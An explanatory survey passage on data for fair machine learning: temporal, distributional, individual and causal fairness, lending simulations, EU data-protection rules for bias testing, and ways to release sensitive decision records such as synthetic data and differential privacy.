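Groups A and B behaved identically. In each, 75% of people got through the first year without an arrest, and 80% of those still followed got through the second, so the two-year rearrest rate is 1 − 0.75 × 0.80 = 40%. If a researcher counts everyone without a recorded arrest as a success, the rate is still 40% in group A but falls to 32% in group B. If the researcher instead deletes the 40 incomplete records, group B's rate becomes 32 of 60, or 53%.

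This calculation assumes that the people whose records ended early were similar to those who remained. That assumption would be wrong if, for example, their records ended because they had moved away to start a job.

To make the correction, researchers need to know how long each person was observed and whether the event had happened by the end. Le Quy and colleagues report that fairness studies normally leave this information out, although some datasets have it, including SUPPORT (hospital patients), KKBox (marketing), and ROSSI and COMPAS (reoffending).

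### Histories made from static data

Without real histories, some researchers turn ordinary tables into streams of records. Le Quy and colleagues describe studies that feed the Adult dataset to a model one record at a time, sometimes sorted by the protected attribute so that the population appears to change. This can test whether an algorithm still works as the mix of people changes. But the records all come from the same 1994 survey, so their order is artificial, and no decision about one record affects a later one.

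Another approach starts with data on real people and simulates what happens to them next. In *Achieving Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*, Hu and Zhang (2022) generated four-step loan histories for 3,000 Taiwanese credit-card customers. Repaying a loan makes a person's financial record look better to the lender, defaulting makes it look worse, and being refused leaves it unchanged. At each step, everyone also receives a fixed increase that depends on their group.

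They then compared four models. The gap is the percentage-point difference in approval rates that they trace to the protected attribute through people's financial records and earlier decisions.

| Model | Gap at step one | Gap at step four | Accuracy at step four |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 3.8 | 43.3 | 81.6% |
| Statistical parity | 3.8 | 39.7 | 84.1% |
| Equal opportunity | 0.6 | 29.5 | 81.3% |
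| Hu and Zhang's method | 6.4 | 0.3 | 68.7% |

The ordinary fairness constraints did not stop the gap from growing, while the new method nearly eliminated it but lost considerable accuracy. Hu and Zhang conclude that constraints designed for a single moment may harm fairness in the long run. In this table, though, both constrained models ended with a smaller gap than the unconstrained one. The constraints did worse than no constraint only in a second experiment, where the starting population was also artificial.

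The rules of that second experiment also favoured one group from the start, whose members received an increase of 1.0 at each step while the others received 0.2. The groups would probably have diverged under most lenders. Hu and Zhang also gave their own method the true rule for how people's finances change, which no real lender would know.

Hu and colleagues (2024) remove that advantage by training a generative model to learn the rule from ten-step histories. However, the histories are simulated, and the researchers used the same generative model to train and evaluate their lending model. If the generative model had learned the wrong rule, the evaluation would have contained the same mistake.

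### A lending simulation in full

In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues used simulations to show that testing a system at a single moment can miss unfairness that builds up later. FairSense, the software that She and colleagues developed, goes further by repeating a simulation under many different assumptions. Its lending study works as follows:

1. The simulation starts with FICO credit scores for white and Black people. (This is not the FICO file on home-equity credit lines.)
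2. A lender sets a score cut-off for each group. One type of lender maximises profit, and the other aims for equal opportunity.
3. Borrowers' scores rise if they repay and fall if they default, with some random variation.
4. The lender decides again, using the new scores, and the cycle repeats.

She and colleagues tried all 768 combinations of two types of lender, eight levels of caution about defaults, four score increases for repayment (8 to 20 points), four score decreases for default (16 to 40 points) and three patterns of change. They repeated each combination until its average result was stable, for a total of 6,844 runs.

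On average, the gap in statistical parity was 3.2 percentage points wider at the end of a run than at the beginning. The gap grew by more than five points in about 45% of the combinations and by at least ten in about 17%.

In a regression of the results on the assumptions, the type of lender explained 77% of the variation, the lender's caution about 9%, and the interaction between the two another 9%. The size of the score decrease after a default explained just over 1%. The profit-maximising lender came out fairer in the long term than the equal-opportunity lender.

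That surprising result depends partly on how the researchers measured unfairness. For the regression, they used the largest increase from the starting gap:

increase = max F(t) − F(1)

F(t) is the gap in statistical parity at step t, and the score is the change in that gap. A lender whose gap grows from 30 points to 32 scores 2, while a lender whose gap grows from 5 to 12 scores 7, even though the second lender's gap is smaller throughout. A lender that starts out very unfair has less room to get worse, so the finding does not show that Black applicants are better off with a lender that only pursues profit.

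She and colleagues point out that Lydia Liu and colleagues (2018) had also found, using a mathematical model, that an equal-opportunity lender can cause unfairness in the long term. This is limited support, because both studies used the same credit scores and She and colleagues took some of their assumptions from the earlier one.

### What assumed dynamics can establish

The assumed score changes determine whether a loan helps the borrower. If a borrower repays with probability p, the expected change in their score is:

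p × increase − (1 − p) × decrease

If repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 8 points and defaulting lowers it by 40, a loan lowers the score of someone with a 70% chance of repaying by 6.4 points on average. If the changes are instead 20 and 16 points, the loan raises that person's score by 9.2 points on average. FairSense includes both assumptions, so lending more to a disadvantaged group could harm the group in some of its runs and help it in others.

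The regression suggests that these differences matter less for the approval gap than the type of lender, at least within the ranges tested. It cannot test assumptions that all 768 combinations share, such as the assumption that a refusal never makes people less likely to apply again.

Eutopia, the simulator that Palit and colleagues released in July 2026, includes this effect. It generates applicants from the Adult dataset, which has no loan records, and trains a simulated lender by trial and error. When the lender aimed for equal opportunity, between 15% and 26% of each group never received a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. When the lender aimed for equal wealth, nearly everyone received a loan, the wealth gap closed, and the lender kept two-thirds of the maximum profit.

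Generous lending looks good in Eutopia because borrowing can never make anyone poorer. A repaid loan increases the borrower's wealth, and a default leaves it unchanged. In FairSense, a default lowers the borrower's score and makes the next loan harder to get. A policy of approving almost everyone could therefore close the gap in Eutopia and widen it in FairSense, and a real bank couldn't use either result to predict the policy's effects.

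Simulations can show that a harmful feedback loop is possible and which assumptions the result depends on. She and colleagues describe their work as "what-if" analysis for this purpose. They add that full validation would mean running a real system under every combination of settings, including harmful ones, which would be ethically questionable.

Checking individual assumptions would be much easier. A credit bureau could publish the average change in score after a repayment, a default or a refusal, separately for each group. Researchers could then replace some of the guesses in FairSense with measurements, without access to individual records. The averages would still reflect the lending rules in force at the time, and people might respond differently if lenders changed those rules.

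## Distributional, individual and causal fairness

Le Quy and colleagues listed distributional fairness beside temporal fairness in their call for new datasets, but did not define it. The term can mean that two groups have the same spread of scores or amounts, that a system divides benefits and burdens justly, or that a model stays fair when the population changes. A later survey by Roy and colleagues, which shares two authors with the original call, uses the phrase "distributive equality" for access to social goods such as jobs. This is weak evidence that the call meant the second sense. Each meaning requires different data, so all three matter here.

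### Equal distributions of scores

Statistical parity compares approval rates at a single cut-off, so two groups with equal rates there may have different rates at other cut-offs. Suppose a lender's model gives three men scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and three women scores of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.6. If the lender approves everyone above 0.5, it approves two out of three in each group. If it raises the cut-off to 0.7, it approves one man and no women.

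Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, call the stricter requirement strong demographic parity. The scores must have the same distribution in every group, so that approval rates match at every cut-off. They measure any departure from this with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average amount by which one group's scores would have to move to match the other's. They prove that for scores between 0 and 1, it equals the gap in approval rates averaged over all cut-offs:

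W = ∫₀¹ |P(S > t | A = 0) − P(S > t | A = 1)| dt

Here S is the score and t the cut-off. If the groups are equally large, we can sort both lists and average the differences:

W = (|0.4 − 0.1| + |0.6 − 0.6| + |0.9 − 0.6|) / 3 = 0.2

Averaging over the cut-offs gives the same result.

| Cut-off | Men approved | Women approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1/3 |
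| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1/3 |
| Above 0.9 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |

The gap is one third over 60% of the range, which averages 0.2.

Comparing average scores is a poor substitute for comparing whole distributions. *Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which four people in one group score 0.4 and a fifth scores 0.9, while all six people in the other group score 0.5. Both averages are 0.5, but most of the first group scores lower than everyone in the second, and the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is 0.16. Han and colleagues found the same pattern in census data on income, where a model had almost no gap in average scores between men and women but clearly different distributions. When they retested existing fairness methods with measures that compare whole distributions, improving fairness reduced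 accuracy more than earlier results had suggested.

*Fairness Through Matching* (2025) also lists the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance and total variation. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest gap at any one cut-off, which is one third in the lending example. Total variation ignores how far apart two scores are, so a group that always scores 0.59 is as different as possible from one that always scores 0.60.

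A weakness of the Wasserstein distance is that it gives every cut-off equal weight. A lender that only uses cut-offs between 0.4 and 0.6 would still approve the men and women above at equal rates. The distance is more useful when the cut-off changes, as in university admissions, where the number of places varies from year to year.

Small groups also make the distance look larger than it is. If a model spreads scores evenly between 0 and 1 for both groups, two samples of 20 people each will differ by about 0.10 on average by chance. With 500 people in each sample, the average distance is about 0.02.

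Researchers can make these comparisons on most existing benchmarks, since they need only the protected attribute and enough features to train a model that produces scores. Lack of data is therefore not the main obstacle to studying the distribution of scores. Le Quy and colleagues made a similar comparison in their survey using ABROCA, the area between the two groups' curves of true positive rate against false positive rate across all cut-offs. On the Taiwanese credit-card data, ABROCA was 0.022, although their other two measures showed no gap.

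### What a yes-or-no label removes

Wages, loan sizes and insurance premiums are harder to study because many datasets reduce these amounts to two values. *Distributionally Fair Stochastic Optimization using Wasserstein Distance* (2024) proves that its Wasserstein measure is equivalent to ordinary statistical parity for yes-or-no outcomes, so the measure adds no information on those datasets.

Suppose three women earn $20,000, $30,000 and $55,000, and three men earn $40,000, $48,000 and $110,000. One person in each group earns more than $50,000, so a dataset with Adult's income label would show no difference between the groups. The Wasserstein distance between the actual incomes is $31,000, and no method can recover it from the labels. Even so, Fabris and colleagues document that researchers have used Adult to test fair regression, which predicts numbers.

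Ding and colleagues recovered the missing incomes when they rebuilt Adult. Adult's documentation mentioned only a "1994 Census database", so they had to identify the survey it came from. They then searched more than 400 survey variables for matches to Adult's columns, and accepted a variable only if every row in Adult had an exact match on it and all the variables already accepted. This worked for 13 of the 15 columns, and a fourteenth, native country, matched very closely. The reconstructed data have 49,531 rows, slightly more than Adult, because the researchers could not reproduce one of Adult's inclusion rules.

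Actual incomes made it possible to test thresholds from $6,000 to $70,000. The usual threshold of $50,000 was nearly twice the median income of $26,000. Achieving statistical parity reduced accuracy much more at thresholds near $25,000 than near $50,000, so Adult understates how much accuracy is lost to fairness at a more typical income. At high thresholds, so few people counted as high earners that estimates of equal opportunity became too uncertain to compare methods.

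Later researchers have used this freedom in different ways. *FETA* (2022) sets the threshold at $30,000, where unfairness is expected to be most severe. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) drops the threshold and predicts the logarithm of income in the 2018 American Community Survey data. The choice of scale affects any fairness comparison. On a logarithmic scale, the difference between $20,000 and $30,000 counts about eight times as much as the difference between $200,000 and $210,000, though the two are equal in dollars.

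Some other open datasets also have numeric outcomes. The Law School data, from a 1991 survey of 163 US law schools, include each student's first-year grade average and whether they passed the bar exam. But grades and incomes are not amounts that a lender or agency decided to give someone. Two familiar datasets come closer. The US mortgage file includes loan amounts and interest rates, and the Italian car insurance data contain quoted prices, although the drivers are invented. *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2023) shows how to use the distance in insurance. It plots one group's scores against the other's, and the distributions match if the line follows the diagonal.

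### A just division of benefits

Equal distributions may still leave one group worse off, because the same decision can help one person and harm another. Blandin and Kash point out in *Fairness Through Counterfactual Utilities* (2021) that a loan benefits a borrower who repays but hurts one who defaults. Standard measures do not account for this difference. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) shows that approval rates and true positive rates are averages of a benefit worth 1 to everyone approved and 0 to everyone refused.

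*Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) replaces these fixed values with choices that an evaluator has to make explicitly: what each decision is worth to the person, which groups to compare, who has an equal claim to the benefit, and what pattern of benefits would be just.

The choices can reverse a verdict. In the earlier loan table, with 100 applicants of each sex, the lender approved 48 men and 56 women who would repay, and 12 men and 4 women who would default. Suppose a loan is worth 1 to a borrower who repays and −2 to one who defaults, and a refusal is worth 0. The average benefit is then:

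- men: (48 × 1 − 12 × 2) / 100 = 0.24
- women: (56 × 1 − 4 × 2) / 100 = 0.48

Women gain twice as much from the same approval rate. If only people who would repay have a claim to a loan, however, the averages equal the true positive rates, 0.80 for men and 0.70 for women, so men gain more. The averages also depend on the values assigned to outcomes. If defaulting counts as a loss of 4 for the borrower instead of 2, the average for all men falls to zero. Fadina and Schmidt (2024), in *When fairness metrics fail*, prove a more general result, that a process can pass a fairness test based on probabilities and still be maximally unfair when its consequences are taken into account.

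Philosophers also disagree about which pattern is just. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) shows what this means in practice with an example in which four models give benefits, such as salaries, to the same five people.

| Model | Benefits | Total | Gini index | Worst-off person | Gini welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 4.0 | 0 | 0.80 | 2.40 |
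| B | 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2 | 4.0 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 2.06 |
| C | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 5.0 | 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| D | 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1, 1.3 | 5.0 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 2.75 |

The Gini index measures inequality and is zero when everyone receives the same. The last column uses a generalised Gini welfare function, which sorts people from worst off to best off and gives the worst off the most weight:

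G = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, with x₁ ≤ … ≤ xₙ and w₁ ≥ … ≥ wₙ ≥ 0

The weights in the table are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, following the Gini-based weights in *Optimizing Generalized Gini Indices for Fairness in Rankings* (Do and Usunier, 2022).

Everyone would choose C if it were available. The hard choice is between A and D. Strict equality favours A, although four of the five people are better off under D and the fifth loses only 2.5%. The maximin rule, which depends only on the worst-off person's benefit, also favours A. The Gini welfare function favours D. A rule that counts the worst-off person's benefit k times and everyone else's once also favours D, unless k is above 51.

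Heidari and colleagues prefer D because someone who did not know which of the five people they would be would have a four-in-five chance of doing better under it. Strict equality can lead to stranger choices than A. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2021) describes two people who could either receive 1 and 10 or both receive 1. A strict egalitarian would choose the second option, although nobody gains from it.

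A Gini welfare function avoids such results, but someone has to choose the weights, and we cannot work out which weights are right by collecting a larger dataset. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that the function becomes maximin if all the weight goes to the worst-off person, while equal weights would rank the models by their totals.

It also matters whether the function is applied to people's chances or to their outcomes. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for applying it to expected returns. Suppose a city tosses a coin to decide which of two families gets a flat. The recorded outcome looks as unequal as possible, even though each family had a 50% chance. A dataset for studying such a system should therefore record each person's chance as well as the result.

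### Why records omit what a decision was worth

To apply any of these principles, a researcher must be able to compare how much different people benefit. Kuppler and colleagues add that equality, priority and sufficiency (the view that everyone should have enough) all depend on what people already have. For example, a dataset showing which jobseekers got training places would also have to include their savings or other resources. Few fairness datasets include this information.

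An organisation has little reason to collect such information and cannot easily find out what a decision is worth to someone. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (Rosenfeld and Xu, 2025) discusses a school that uses results from earlier years to predict which students would pass an exam with extra help. The school has records of who passed, but not of how much passing mattered to each student. If it asked, students competing for places would have a reason to exaggerate.

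Researchers therefore often assume the values. German Credit comes with a table of costs for wrong predictions, and Blandin and Kash assume that the same costs apply to applicants and the lender. This is hard to defend, because when a loan is wrongly refused, the lender may lose a little interest while the applicant may lose a home. Heidari and colleagues calculate each person's benefit using the model's prediction and the recorded outcome, for example as prediction minus outcome plus one. This approach is vulnerable to label bias. If an employer underpays a woman and a model predicts the same low salary, the formula gives her the same benefit as a man whose fair salary the model predicts correctly.

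Ranking systems are easier to study because researchers can estimate how much attention an item gets from its position in the list. Do and Usunier treat this exposure as the benefit to the item's producer. Exposure is only a proxy for benefit, since the same attention may be worth more to an unknown musician than to a famous one. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) proposes asking both decision makers and the people affected what they value. These questions may work better in a separate study than in an application form.

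An experiment can measure how much people gained from a programme. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, used data from PROGRESA, a Mexican anti-poverty programme, to estimate its effects on different households' consumption, child health and school attendance. Indigenous households benefited most. The programme gave them priority, but less than their larger gains would have justified, so its allocation was consistent with valuing the same gain 11.7% less if it went to an indigenous household. The best order of priority also depends on the goal. Richer households should come first if the government cares only about schooling, and indigenous households if it cares only about health.

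This method requires a large sample and experimental variation in access for every type of household, including those that the final policy excludes. Even PROGRESA's data were too small to estimate separate relative values of health, schooling and consumption for different households, but they come closer than any credit or hiring benchmark to measuring the value of a decision.

### Fairness in a different population

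A hospital may buy a model that treated men and women equally where its developer tested it but treats them unequally among the hospital's own patients. This is distribution shift between places rather than over time.

A shift in the population can create a gap between groups even if the model applies the same rule to everyone. Suppose a lender's model approves 80% of salaried applicants and 40% of self-employed ones, regardless of sex. In the city where the lender built the model, half of the men and half of the women are self-employed, so the model approves 60% of each group. In a second city, 25% of men and 75% of women are self-employed, so the model approves 70% of men and 50% of women.

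To find this gap, a researcher needs only the applicants' features and sex in the second city. Equal opportunity requires more, because self-employed people may also repay at a different rate there. A benchmark for this kind of fairness should therefore pair two populations and provide:

- the same variables for both, with the same definitions and codes;
- protected attributes for both;
- true outcomes for both, including those of people the system refused;
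- an account of how each sample came about, so that nobody mistakes a difference in sampling for a difference in population.

German Credit and the Taiwanese credit-card data could not serve as such a pair, because the first describes loan applications and the second the payment histories of existing customers. The American Community Survey tasks fit much better, since they use the same questions in every state and year, but they contain no decisions. An international bank that uses the same application form in several countries could probably supply data with both shared questions and decisions.

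### Judging who is similar

Group measures are averages, so they cannot tell a refused applicant whether the lender approved someone just like her. Individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues formalised, requires a system to treat similar people similarly. For scores, we can write the condition for any two people i and j as:

|S(i) − S(j)| ≤ d(i, j)

The distance d measures how different the two people are for the purpose of the decision. Suppose two applicants have the same income and debts, but one spent three years out of work to look after a child. The model scores them 0.7 and 0.5. If the career break should hardly matter, d might be 0.05, and the 0.2 difference in scores is unfair. If the break is a good reason for caution, d might be 0.3, and the same scores are acceptable. The usual columns in a credit dataset do not include d.

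In *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data with Human Supervision* (2019), Hanchen Wang and colleagues collected human judgements about COMPAS defendants and used them to learn measures of similarity. Some shortcut like this is unavoidable, because the 7,214 defendants in COMPAS form about 26 million pairs, too many to judge one by one. The learned measures matched people's judgements better than simple geometric distance did.

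A similarity dataset also reflects the views of its judges. If they think that a criminal record makes two defendants very different, a model can give those defendants very different scores and pass the test, even if one has a record only because the police patrolled his street more. A useful dataset would include several people's judgments of each pair, with information about who those people are, so that researchers could see where they disagree.

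Many tests of language models use cases that vary only the identity of the person described. These cases avoid the problem of measuring similarity, because two applicants who differ only in name have a distance of zero by design. But they are the easiest cases, and they do not show how to account for the career break. Individual fairness is also not enough on its own, because a lender that refuses everyone satisfies it.

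### Causal models and experiments

A decision is causally fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. A table of past decisions is not enough to establish this. In the Law School data, 92.1% of white students and 72.3% of other students passed the bar exam. Le Quy and colleagues fitted a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables depend on which, and found that bar exam results depended on race, admission test scores and undergraduate grades. The arrows in such a network represent statistical dependence, so they do not show what would have happened to a student's result if her race had been different.

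An invented example shows why the difference matters. A lender approves 80% of applicants with a long credit history and 30% of those with a short one, regardless of sex. Long histories are more common among the men (70%) than the women (30%), so the lender approves 65% of men and 45% of women overall.

If banks used to refuse accounts to women, being a woman shortened these applicants' histories, and the whole 20-point gap is an effect of sex. If instead the lender advertised mainly to young women and older men, the histories differ because of age. A woman in this pool would have had the same short history as a man of her age, and sex would have no effect. Both explanations can produce the same table of sex, history and approvals.

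To choose between them, a researcher needs a causal model that states which variables influence which, and evidence for each link. The dataset should include the common causes of those variables, such as age in this example, and the dates of events, because a later event cannot have caused an earlier one. Even with such a model, people have to decide which effects are unfair. One might hold today's lender responsible for repeating the effects of past discrimination, or only for any discrimination it adds.

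Some measures of the effort a rejected applicant would need to make to be approved also depend on a causal model. A pay rise, for example, might also increase a person's savings, so a measure that treated the two as separate tasks would overstate the effort. Gohar and colleagues describe a causal measure that compares the effort the same person would need to make as a member of each group.

Blandin and Kash instead ask what would have happened under another decision. They imagine defendants who will reoffend only if a judge sends them to prison. If an algorithm predicts that they will reoffend and the judge imprisons them, the prediction comes true, and refusing them leniency looks correct in the records. The algorithm can then satisfy equal opportunity by making people unqualified for leniency. No dataset contains both outcomes for the same person, but if decisions are randomly assigned,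 researchers can at least estimate the average difference between the outcomes.

Researchers cannot randomly assign a person's ethnicity, but they can randomize how an employer perceives it. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent almost 5,000 invented CVs with randomly assigned names to employers in Boston and Chicago. CVs with typically white names received a callback 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with typically Black names. The gap of 3.2 percentage points has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

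The data are public and record how real employers responded, which the open CV collections do not. Because the names were assigned at random, researchers can attribute the gap to them without a causal model. However, a name may suggest social class as well as race, so its effect may not be due to race alone. The data also stop at the callback. The applicants did not exist, so nobody can check who would have got the job or done it well, and researchers cannot use the data to test equal opportunity.

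A much larger audit by Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 companies. Distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a response by 2.1 percentage points. The evidence is strong for large employers as a group but much weaker for any one of them, since each company received only about 770 applications on average. If a quarter of applications get a response, the estimated gap at a single company has a margin of error of roughly six points, nearly three times the average effect.

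## Why the data are not public and how they could be released

Employers rarely publish what they did with real job applications, so Kline, Rose and Walters sent them invented ones. Banks and public agencies are just as reluctant to publish their decisions. Data protection law restricts the most sensitive fields, a release could expose customers or business secrets, and many organisations never asked people for their protected attributes. The remedies also differ, and some let a company test its own system without giving outsiders anything.

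### What the law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the processing of "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. The notes to *Article 4a* in artificialintelligenceact.eu's annotated copy of the EU's AI Act list these categories: race and ethnicity, religious and philosophical beliefs, political views, trade union membership, health, sex life and sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify people. Disability usually falls under health. Sex, age and nationality are not on the list, so this rule helps explain why European datasets omit information on religion, but not why they omit sex. A bank still needs a legal basis to publish any personal data.

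The GDPR's exceptions include explicit consent, research under suitable national or EU law, and substantial public interest. Article 10(5) of the AI Act of 2024 used the public-interest exception to let providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, process special categories of data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced Article 10(5) with a broader Article 4a in July 2026. The new article also covers deployers (the organisations that use a system) and the providers and deployers of AI systems that are not high-risk. One reason given is that a tool that scores applications for public permits can shut a group out of a service even if the law does not class the tool as high-risk.

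The European Commission wanted to relax the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities recommended keeping the strict test, as the National Law Review reported. The legislators restored it, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

An organisation that relies on Article 4a has to meet six conditions:

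- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to find and correct the bias;
- technical measures limit re-use of the data and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes;
- only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access;
- no other party receives the data or gains access to it;
- the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first;
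- its records explain why it needed these data and why other data would not do.

An employer that uses Article 4a to ask applicants for their ethnic origin can compare shortlisting rates across ethnic groups and adjust its software. But it can't give the records to a university and has to delete them when it has finished, so they can't become an open benchmark or a panel that follows people for years. The employer could probably still publish a table of counts, as Amsterdam did for its welfare model, because large counts don't identify individuals.

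Article 4a also states that it creates no duty to look for bias in systems that are not high-risk. The duty does exist for high-risk systems, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the same reform moved their deadlines to 2027 and 2028.

prEN 18283, a technical standard still in draft, will partly determine what these companies have to test. Work on it began in November 2024 and the published draft is dated November 2026, according to the German standards body's project page, *Artificial Intelligence* (DIN, 2026). *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) reports that the draft opened for public comment in October and will help define what counts as fair under the Act.

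The draft's scope covers any data used to build or assess a system, so it could improve companies' private test data, but the scope does not mention publishing those data. It also covers bias that is "unwanted" according to the provider's and deployer's specification, which appears to let companies partly decide which disparities matter.

The comments may not change the first edition, because CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards organisations, decided that AI standards can skip the final formal vote if the consultation goes well. They then deal with the comments in the next version. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman called for these bodies to work more openly (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

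A separate reform of EU data law is under negotiation. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the member states agreed in October 2026 on a position that would allow more personal data to be used for AI training while protecting trade secrets. If it became law, this position would make training easier for companies but would not give outside researchers access to any records.

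Wang and colleagues, who surveyed fairness methods for incomplete demographic data, note that US creditors generally have to ensure fairness without collecting an applicant's race, religion, national origin or sex. Mortgage lenders are the main exception, because a disclosure law requires them to report race, ethnicity and sex. That is why the best open lending data are about mortgages and not credit cards. Legislatures could fill other gaps the same way, by requiring lenders to collect and publish data they would never release voluntarily. But if a federal agency dropped a question on ethnicity from a survey or a lending form, researchers could keep using the old files but could not measure later changes.

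### A bank's records turned into public data

Where the obstacle is confidentiality, an organisation can publish artificial records that resemble the real ones. The best-known example in fairness research is Bank Account Fraud, a suite of six datasets from the fraud-detection company Feedzai. *Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, 2022) describes how the suite was made from a large bank's records of online applications for an account and credit card. Some applicants were fraudsters using stolen or invented identities, who would spend the whole credit line and disappear. If a model flags an honest applicant as a fraudster, the bank denies that person an account.

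The work took several steps:

1. The researchers trained 200 fraud models on the real data, took the features that mattered most to the best five, and cut these from 43 to 30 by hand. Fewer features make it harder to recognise an applicant.
2. They added random noise to every column and put age and income into bands. The noise lowered a model's fraud detection rate by about five percentage points.
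3. They trained 70 generators on the noisy data. Each was a generative adversarial network, in which one network invents records and another tries to tell them from real ones. Twenty failed to reproduce the monthly pattern of applications and fraud.
4. They drew 2.5 million records from a generator and kept one million that matched the bank's monthly pattern.
5. They removed any artificial record that was identical to a real one, and kept the generator itself private.

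The suite has a base dataset and five variants with biases that the researchers chose. Each dataset covers eight months. The groups are applicants over 50, who are the minority in the bank's records, and everyone else.

| Dataset | Minority's share | Fraud rate: majority | Fraud rate: minority | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's records | 20% | 1% | 2% | |
| Base | 23% | 0.9% | 1.8% | Nothing |
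| Variant I | 10% | 1.1% | 1.1% | Smaller minority, equal fraud rates |
| Variant II | 50% | 0.4% | 1.9% | Wider gap in fraud rates |
| Variant III | 50% | 1.1% | 1.1% | Fraud easier to spot in the majority |
| Variant IV | 50% | 0.3%, later 1.5% | 1.7%, later 1.5% | Gap in fraud rates ends after six months |
| Variant V | 50% | 1.1% | 1.1% | As Variant III, for six months only |

Jesus and colleagues trained 100 models on the first six months of each dataset and tested them on the last two. On the base version, the models that caught the most fraud were more than three times as likely to flag honest applicants over 50 as younger ones. Many models were fairer on Variant I, but that variant changed both the size of the minority and its fraud rate, so the result cannot be attributed to either change alone. Models were no less fair on Variant II than on the base version, although the gap in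 fraud rates between the groups was much wider. The best models on the base version were often not the best on the variants where the bias changed over time.

These results concern the artificial data, which are an imperfect copy of the real data. The table shows how much fraud a model caught when it was allowed to flag 5% of honest applicants.

| Trained on | Tested on | Fraud caught |
|---|---|---|
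| Real records | Real records | 75.4% |
| Artificial records | Real records | 62.7% |
| Artificial records | Artificial records | 56.0% |
| Real records | Artificial records | 37.2% |

Jesus and colleagues suggest that the features' correlations with fraud became slightly weaker in the copy. In their figures for 25 features, 14 correlations became stronger and nine weaker, but those for the two most informative features fell by about half or more (from 0.090 to 0.050, and from 0.089 to 0.037). An outsider cannot tell whether copying also shrank or widened the threefold disparity between age groups. The bank could settle this by publishing the disparity in its real records.

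The suite narrows several gaps by offering a million records per dataset, dates, and a task that banks perform. Selective labels are a smaller problem than in most lending data because the bank had screened out only people who failed legal checks or basic conditions such as being at least 18. But age is the only attribute in the suite that discrimination law commonly protects. The other protected attributes the researchers suggest are income and employment status. The data also do not show which applicants the bank turned away.

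### Comparing ways to release data

Secure access avoids the distortion because researchers work with the real records. The organisation, or a trusted host such as a national statistics office, keeps the data on its own computers. Approved researchers log in, run their analyses and take out only results that staff have checked, for instance to make sure no table describes just two or three people. Statistics offices have worked this way for decades.

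Access to individual records in a secure environment is probably the best remedy when the data exist but are closed. With such access, for example, the auditors of the Dutch student-grant algorithm could have linked records and directly compared students with and without a migration background. They would still have lacked outcomes for students whom nobody had reviewed.

Data that can be used only with approval are not open, and other researchers need their own approval before they can repeat a study. The organisation that controls access may also turn away critics. An independent host would reduce that risk if it judged applications by published rules and accepted journalists as well as academics.

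Generators such as BiasOnDemand produce artificial people with a chosen amount of group imbalance, historical bias or measurement error. If one creates 1,000 qualified women and then records 200 of them as unqualified, a researcher can test whether a fairness method finds those 200. This is impossible with COMPAS because nobody knows which defendants reoffended without being caught. Such generators are well suited to testing methods against label bias and selective labels, where the missing variable was never recorded, but they provide no evidence about what any employer or court does.

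**Differential privacy.** Ordinary synthetic data carry a risk that a generator has memorised real people. Differential privacy limits the risk with a mathematical guarantee. If D and D′ are two datasets that differ in one person's record, and M is the process that produces the release, then for any set S of possible releases:

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

ε is the privacy budget. At ε = 0.05, including one person's record can make any given release at most 1.05 times as likely, so the release reveals almost nothing about that person. At ε = 10, the limit is about 22,000 times, which is a very weak guarantee. No analysis done after the data are released can weaken the guarantee.

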